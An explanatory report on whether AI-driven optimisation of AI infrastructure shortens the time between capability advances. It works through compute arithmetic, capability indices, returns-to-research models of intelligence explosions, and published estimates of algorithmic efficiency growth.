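# AI-driven optimisation of AI infrastructure and the pace of AI progress

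## The question and the quantities it turns on

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, are trained and run on AI infrastructure. This includes thousands of specialised chips working in parallel and the software for training and serving models. It also includes kernels, which are small programs that each carry out a single operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Compilers translate researchers' code into instructions for the hardware, and schedulers decide which job runs on which machine. Engineers have tuned this infrastructure by hand for years, and AI systems now do part of the work by writing kernels, adjusting schedules and helping to design chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, is a well-known example. Some researchers expect a feedback loop, because better infrastructure is then used to train and run the next AI systems.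 The question is whether this work can shorten the time between capability advances, and if so by how much.

### From experiment to product

Most of the computing behind a new model happens before its final training run. Researchers test ideas in experiments of various sizes, generate synthetic data (training material that other models write) and train models they never release. The final run starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The company then serves the model, which means running it for customers and its own staff.

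Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it went on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs keep chips less busy during experiments than during final runs.

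Infrastructure matters at every stage, in different ways. A better kernel speeds up any job that uses it. A better scheduler fills the idle hours between experiments, which a better kernel cannot do. Serving software determines how many requests one chip can handle, whether they come from customers or from AI agents doing research.

### Four quantities in one example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. A simple product links them:

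training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of these chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs 48 million dollars. The assumed utilisation and price are within the ranges that Denain and Wu use for pre-training, which are 15 to 35 per cent and 1.50 to 3 dollars an hour.

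Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. AI software progress is growth in A from any source except more hardware, so better data counts. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A, which gives the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to do as well. New kernels might lift utilisation from 30 to 36 per cent, a better training method might double A, or both might happen.

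| Case | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | A | Effective compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 100 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| New kernels, same model | 36% | 83 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| New kernels, same 100 days | 36% | 100 | 3.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Better training method | 30% | 100 | 2.6 | 2 | 5.1 |
| New kernels and better method | 36% | 100 | 3.1 | 2 | 6.2 |

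The kernels change how long an operation takes without changing A. The developer can use the time saved to make the run shorter and cheaper, or to do a bigger run.

### Measuring the interval

We can define the interval between capability advances as the time it takes to make a fixed gain on a capability scale. If the best models improve by 15 index points a year, a 5-point gain takes four months, or two months at twice that rate.

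The time between product releases is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro two months after GPT-5 in 2025, and the frontier rose by 0.3 points on the scale described below. In spring 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gain was 3.2 points. A company can halve the time between releases by shipping smaller improvements, without any change in the underlying pace.

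The scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests with fixed scoring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so the expected score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. Fitting all the known scores at once places every model on one scale, even models never run on the same test, so the scale stays usable after any single benchmark stops being useful. Its zero and unit are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

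Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year, so a 5-point gain used to take ten months and now takes a little over four.

A single score can hide differences between specific abilities. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, which is the ability that matters most for tuning infrastructure, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167, against 164 for GPT-6 Astra.

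A second measure, the time horizon, is closer to that kind of work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

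Single time horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Growth rates, which matter more for a question about pace, are more robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The newest models are harder to measure because few tasks are long enough to test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

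The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a fixed step in capability score multiplies the time horizon by a roughly fixed factor, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But doublings of the horizon are not necessarily equal advances. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A run of quick doublings may partly reflect an easier part of the scale.

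### Four ways to shorten the interval

The most direct channel is a shorter training run. In the example, the new kernels save 17 days. If each generation can start only when the last has finished, the interval between models shortens by 17 days. If the work overlaps, as it easily can, every future model arrives 17 days earlier, but the interval stays the same.

Faster infrastructure also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, which may matter more, given where the money goes. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the mechanism: researchers supply ideas and the code to test them, computing power runs the tests, and a shortage of either limits the usefulness of the other. The paper uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On that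 equation, experiments that run 20 per cent faster raise the rate of progress by only about 9 per cent, because the supply of good ideas has not grown with the speed of the experiments.

Or the developer can keep the run at 100 days and put more effective compute into it, as in the third row of the table. The developer then gets a better model without buying more chips.

The last channel is inference, the computing that a trained model uses when it works. If serving software halves the cost of running a model, the same budget can run twice as many AI researchers. In Greenblatt's equation, that would speed up software progress by up to 46 per cent if AI did all the research labour, and by less while humans still do some of it. Cheaper inference also helps training, since reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing attempts. Utilisation there is low and poorly known, so there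 is probably a lot of room to improve it. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix.

### A head start or a higher rate

A one-time saving, whichever channel it takes, moves progress forward by a fixed amount of time, but the rate of progress rises only if savings keep coming.

If the 20 per cent gain from the new kernels is used for a bigger run, it gives a head start of about six weeks. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend an extra 20 per cent would have arrived anyway in that time (ln 1.2 / ln 5 = 0.11 years). Afterwards the curve has the same slope as before, and a 5-point gain still takes four months. The head start is shorter still when measured against effective compute, which grows faster because A is rising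 too.

Suppose instead that AI systems find a further 20 per cent every year, beyond what human engineers would have found. Training compute then grows sixfold a year instead of fivefold. If capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute is all that drives it, the interval shrinks by a tenth, from four months to about 3.6. The 20 per cent has to be additional because past growth already includes the gains from years of hand-tuning. An AI system that only replaces the engineers' usual savings saves their wages but does not change the trend.

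Utilisation cannot supply such a stream for long, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Raising it from 30 per cent to that limit would multiply training compute by 3.3, a one-time gain equal to about nine months of growth at the recent pace.

A permanent 20 per cent speed-up in experiments makes research faster on every later day, but it may still give only a fixed head start. That depends on whether ideas get harder to find, a question behind much of the disagreement about AI improving AI. If they do, steady progress needs ever more research input, and a single increase only brings forward a level of input that was coming anyway. For a company whose experiment compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which quarterly sales of AI computing power have been growing, a 20 per cent speed-up is worth about ten weeks of growth. Progress speeds up for a while, gains at most those ten weeks, and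 returns to its old pace. If a constant research effort could sustain constant growth, the speed-up would last.

Reasoning models brought both a one-off rise in performance and a trend two to three times faster, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On the ECI trend lines, the jump in September 2024 was nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By the end of February 2025, the faster trend had widened the gap between the old and new lines to over 8 points.

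Most infrastructure gains are far too small to see this way. A six-week head start amounts to at most 1.5 points on the ECI, while the 90 per cent prediction band around the current trend is about 8 points wide.

### What a count of operations leaves out

The usual estimates of software progress do not settle the matter either. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the subject, the standard definition measures how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same capability. Training compute is a number of operations, so a kernel that performs the same operations in half the time does not count as software progress.

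Number formats show how large the omission can be. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit arithmetic for most models. For the one model in their sample trained with 8-bit numbers, they raise the chip's peak speed from 9.89 × 10¹⁴ to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If utilisation stays the same, the same hardware does about 50% more computing. This gain appears in the statistics as extra training compute, indistinguishable from buying more chips. The estimates also exclude savings in inference, which determine how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. A correct measurement of algorithmic progress can therefore miss most of what a faster stack contributes.

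## Models of AI speeding up its own development

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument depends on this process repeating, with each system building a successor that is better than it at building the next one.

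Repetition does not guarantee an explosion, though. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, even an endless series adds up to only twice the first improvement. Improvements might also stay the same size but take longer and longer to find. Good's argument leaves out how hard the next improvement will be to find, and it may well be harder than the last, because researchers usually find the easy ones first.

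### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard model of this problem, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour, it reads:

yearly increase in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β is positive, so each further percentage gain is harder as A rises.

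Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed staff, this rate falls as A grows. To hold it steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ/β

This ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 1, every doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. If r is 2, one doubling of effort buys two doublings of efficiency. (Strictly, r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the cumulative total doubles just as often.)

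*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this picture. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies suggest the same is true of software and AI algorithms, as long as humans do the research.

### Adding AI to the research staff

To model the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues replace labour with a broader research effort, R, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. They then add links from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from more capable AI to greater research effort.

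Suppose A rises by 1 per cent while human staff and chips stay fixed. Let κ be the percentage by which capability then rises, and let ρ be the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1 per cent of capability. Both are elasticities. Research effort goes up by ρκ per cent, and discoveries go up by λρκ per cent as a result. The higher level of A also changes the flow of discoveries directly, by (1 − β) per cent. Growth in A speeds up only if the flow of discoveries rises by more than the 1 per cent that A itself has risen:

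(1 − β) + λρκ > 1

λρκ > β

(λ/β) × ρ × κ > 1

Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs, requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. The product can exceed 1 without AI doing all the research. It could also fall short even if AI did all of it, a possibility Good missed. The three numbers can change over time, so the product may exceed 1 for a few years and then drop below it.

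A feedback loop whose product is below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If the product is 0.5, a gain from outside inputs leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. In the long run, efficiency would then grow twice as fast as it would with the same growth in staff and chips but no loop. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − product). The interval between capability advances could therefore shrink substantially without self-sustaining acceleration, although progress would slow again once the staff and chips stopped growing.

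Infrastructure enters this model mostly through R. A faster kernel does not change A, but it lets the same chips run more experiments and more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a second kind of software progress with its own feedback loop, in which AI improves the serving software, the same chips then run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve both training and serving. This loop adds to the main one, so the total could exceed 1 even if the main loop alone would not. They think the inference loop is currently weak, because AI agents working on one optimisation problem quickly ran out of improvements.

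### The simpler test: is r above 1?

Much of the debate uses a simpler condition, that r exceeds 1, from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This is the three-number test in the special case where AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. That makes ρκ equal to 1, and the test depends only on r.

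Eth and Davidson illustrate the point with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI researcher needs two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by that factor, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the whole infinite series ends after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

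Estimates of r come from comparing the growth in an algorithm's efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on it. Forethought takes these from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for true-or-false logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 |
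| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, most of them only slightly, and the uncertainty is large. The estimate Eth and Davidson trust most, for computer vision, has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. None of the five estimates is for language models. Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew.

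Eth and Davidson first raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out post-training and new AI capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. (Spending and staffing records could help show how much research depends on computing power.) Their conclusion that such an explosion is at least decently likely rests on judgement as much as on measurement, because the final range extends well to either side of 1, the threshold for an explosion.

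### Putting numbers into the three-part test

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the values in the longer condition for today's AI research, in which humans still do much of the work. They take a threefold yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study of pre-training. Staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have each also grown about threefold a year. Dividing the log growth of efficiency by the log growth of these inputs gives returns to research of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

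One estimate of κ, the response of capability to gains in efficiency, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treats one ECI point as one unit of the logarithm of capability. Across models, ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. If a gain in efficiency improves a model as much as an equal gain in compute, κ is also about 6.5.

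The response of research effort is the number nobody has measured, so they turn the question round and solve for it:

1 × ρ × 6.5 > 1, so ρ > 0.15

One more ECI point must increase research effort by 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

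They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude multiplied their output about fourfold, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6. A loop strength of 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

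### Why the measured rate matters so much

The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Published estimates of that rate use different data and definitions, and they vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold only for threefold growth. The other rows below are recalculated with their formula, keeping research effort growing threefold a year and the response of capability at 6.5.

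| Yearly growth in A | Returns to research | Research effort needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13–14% | No |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |

The slowest estimate of efficiency growth is for pre-training at frontier scale, and the fastest is for all software progress together. With everything else unchanged, the calculation switches from fading to accelerating progress at around sevenfold growth a year. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is making up for it, and progress on a fixed stock of chips and staff would fade. Today's AI would already be good enough to keep progress accelerating if efficiency grows tenfold, because the same research effort then produces twice as many doublings. No other input to the calculation has published estimates that fall so clearly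 on both sides of the threshold.

One reason to be careful with the bottom row is that research effort may well be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing tenfold, as efficiency is, returns would be back at 1 and the threshold back at 15 per cent.

The other is that the inputs have to be consistent with each other. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, a response of 6.5 implies that the best models gain about 25 ECI points a year, but the measured trend is 14. Matching that trend requires a response of about 3.6, which brings the threshold back up to 13 per cent. The same correction raises the threshold for threefold efficiency growth from 15 to 19 per cent. This check is rough, because good figures for the training compute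 of recent models are scarce. Still, it suggests that a high rate of software progress is weaker evidence for acceleration than the table implies, because each doubling of efficiency seems to add less capability when efficiency is growing that fast.

The 9 per cent figure is also weak. It relies on people's own impressions of their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research effort, and experiments still take as long as the chips need to run them. The fraction also combines figures for two different models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

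A second way of estimating ρ also gives a reason to think the figure is too high. Judging by a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference, an ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on inference gives ρ. Even at the top of the range, a ρ of 9 per cent would require nearly a third of all research spending to go on inference, and 15 per cent would require about half. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the real share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

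The most important counterargument may be that the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, while the condition is about the next point. If the first eight points had lifted output by only a fifth, the last eight would have had to supply the rest of the fourfold gain, at roughly 15 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as models improve, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They found that AI progress was probably not self-sustaining over that period, but this is weak evidence about 2027.

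The calculation also treats efficiency and compute as interchangeable, which may be wrong. If the best new methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose gains grow with training compute, a burst of ideas could speed up progress much less on a fixed stock of chips than while compute is growing. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping until compute increases. They add that this limit may be avoidable. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were looking for improvements at those scales, and AI working with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that don't need more compute.

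### How big and how fast?

A product of 1.01 and a product of 3 both meet the condition for accelerating progress, but their practical effects would be very different. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to estimate the size and timing of the acceleration in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the point when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, and hold computing power fixed from then on.

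In their simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds things up. They draw the inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
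| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on surveys of a few AI researchers and on a simple formula. In that formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times.

Their estimate of r starts at 1.4, the figure for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces cleverer AI researchers, and raise it to 4 for post-training. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines, which offer new easy improvements, and to 1.2 because software will have less room to improve by 2030. Each adjustment is defensible but uncertain, and making any two of the cuts slightly larger would put the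 median below 1.

Estimates of the room for improvement are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such AI will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. They also guess how far the brain is from the best possible learner. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. They attribute half of the usual AI progress to more compute, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

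It is easy to read these as probabilities that AI progress will take off by itself, but most of what happens in the first year comes from the initial speed-up. If software simply went on at its new pace for a year, with no acceleration or slowdown, three years of progress would need a speed-up of six times and ten years would need 20 times. The chance of drawing numbers that high from their range is easy to work out:

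| Progress achieved | Simulated | At a constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop shows up in the four-month figures, which a constant pace cannot explain, but over a year the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or reach the ceiling. So someone who rejects a software intelligence explosion, but accepts that full automation would make software progress eight times faster, should still expect about four years of progress in the first year. The assumed speed-up therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as r.

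Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI helps more and more over several years before it takes over the work completely. In that version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 32 per cent, presumably because it starts with a higher r and more room to improve. They describe the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

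### How short can the loop get?

Each cycle of improvement takes time, because a person or an AI has to design the next model, test the design and train the model. Ord calls this time the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive growth can be. In the usual models, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, capability may still rise faster and faster, but it cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

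The standard equations miss a class of growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date. If the yearly increase in A is proportional to A × log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but never infinite. The models that researchers usually borrow from economics use powers of A instead, and these go directly from exponential growth to growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects literal infinity, but someone who fits such a curve to data and reads off a date is relying on a choice of equation that the data may not support.

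The time between capability advances cannot be shorter than the generation time. If a training run always takes two months, fully retrained models will be at least two months apart, however many AI researchers there are. Forethought argues that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company can cut the run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. When Davidson and Houlden built this into their simulation, the results barely changed. Faster kernels and better use of chips shorten the run directly, so infrastructure work is more valuable here than the size of its gains would suggest. The ceiling on chip utilisation limits how much time this can save.

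Shorter runs help only if the research between them keeps up. The usual models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. A million engineers arriving at a factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. AIs doing research can share code and results instantly, so they should be much easier to coordinate than people, but only so many can do useful, different things at any given moment.

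On this view the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If the means of dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the r > 1 test still works. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only just keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise forever. An r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Almost nobody has tried to measure how well AI research divides up, though Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when adding more stops helping.

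### Chips and revenue

The models so far treat chips as fixed for simplicity, though no one expects them to be. More capable AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips make AI more capable. This loop could sustain itself even if algorithms never improved. AI can also help design better chips and, eventually, manufacture them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the technological and economic feedback loops together. They find that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, leads within six years to a singularity, their word for growth without limit in finite time. In their model, bottlenecks do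 not prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The result shows how loops that are too weak individually can be strong enough together. It is weaker as a forecast because it assumes full automation of software research, which is the hard part. It also describes growth without limit, and Ord's point about generation time applies to it.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each loop, on its own, could sustain accelerating progress. The estimates are judgements: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops with higher probabilities would take longer to speed up progress, because a software improvement can be in use the same day, while a new chip design has to go through a factory and a new factory takes years to build.

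The revenue loop already exists in a small way. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, but investors fund most of the companies' spending. For now, whether more capable AI leads to more chips depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations could rise or fall much faster than actual earnings. It also depends on whether people let data centres be built near them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

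### Acceleration in some abilities only

All of these models use a single number for capability. But the feedback loop depends on AI's ability to improve AI, which could grow faster than its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. For broad capability to accelerate too, gains in efficiency must keep improving it.

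They consider a narrow acceleration the more likely of the two in the near term. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, games and much of programming, and this is true of a good deal of infrastructure work. A program can check that a new kernel gives the right output and time it. Testing whether a new architecture will still be better at a thousand times the scale is far more expensive, and judging whether a research direction is worth two years is harder still. AI systems could get rapidly better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems while their usefulness in a hospital or a law firm improves at the old pace. On an index that combines many benchmarks, this would look like a moderate general acceleration.

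The same unevenness can stop the loop itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent. Making it ten times cheaper again saves less than another 5 per cent of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which efficiency climbs quickly until there is little left to gain from the process AI can improve, then stalls until the other process improves. The spurt is even shorter for a process close to its physical limit, such as a kernel that already runs at half the chip's top speed.

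Narrow progress might also spread to other fields. An AI system that only searches for better training methods could find one that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Such a method would also help in hospitals and law firms.

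## Statistical estimates of how fast AI software improves

Published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, a key input to the feedback-loop calculations, range from under 3× to about 60× a year. Researchers cannot measure this rate directly, so they infer it from the release dates, training compute and some measure of the ability of existing models. Some fit one equation to many models, while others pick a level of ability and track the least training compute that reaches it.

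### One equation for many models

A language model's errors fall in a regular way as the model and its training data get bigger, a pattern known as a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added the passage of time to it:

loss = E + a / (N × e^(mt))^x + b / (D × e^(nt))^y

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and t is the number of years since a base date. E, a, b, x and y are constants. The additions, m and n, are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate m + n. If, after a year of better methods, one parameter is as effective as 1.5 were before, and one token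 as effective as 1.8, the compute needed for the same loss falls by a factor of 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7.

Ho and his co-authors collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on standard collections of English text. They compared about 90 versions of their equation and chose one that did well at predicting the scores of models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7× improvement a year that is usually rounded to 3×. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× down to 1.8× a year. Epoch AI reports a later calculation on updated data that widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

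*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a similar idea to capability scores, which cover far more than text prediction. There Ho and colleagues use a simpler equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparisons within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that differ in size but share a training recipe. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

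Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes to it change the estimate a lot. One research team using one collection of scores got central estimates from 2.7× to 20× a year. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4×, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20×. Using every model with a known training compute gives 2.7×, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. This last estimate is probably too low, because newer models are both bigger and better made, so the slope attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date together gives 20× (7× to 40×), but the two rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

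### The least compute that reaches a given level

The other method is simpler and compares two models directly. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and it scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months is equivalent to 10^(12/7.5), or about 40× a year.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used this pair to check a larger calculation. The calculation used Epoch AI's training compute estimates for about 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds five points apart, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. In the median fit, the compute needed fell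 by 16× a year. An average weighted towards the thresholds Scher trusted more gave 57×.

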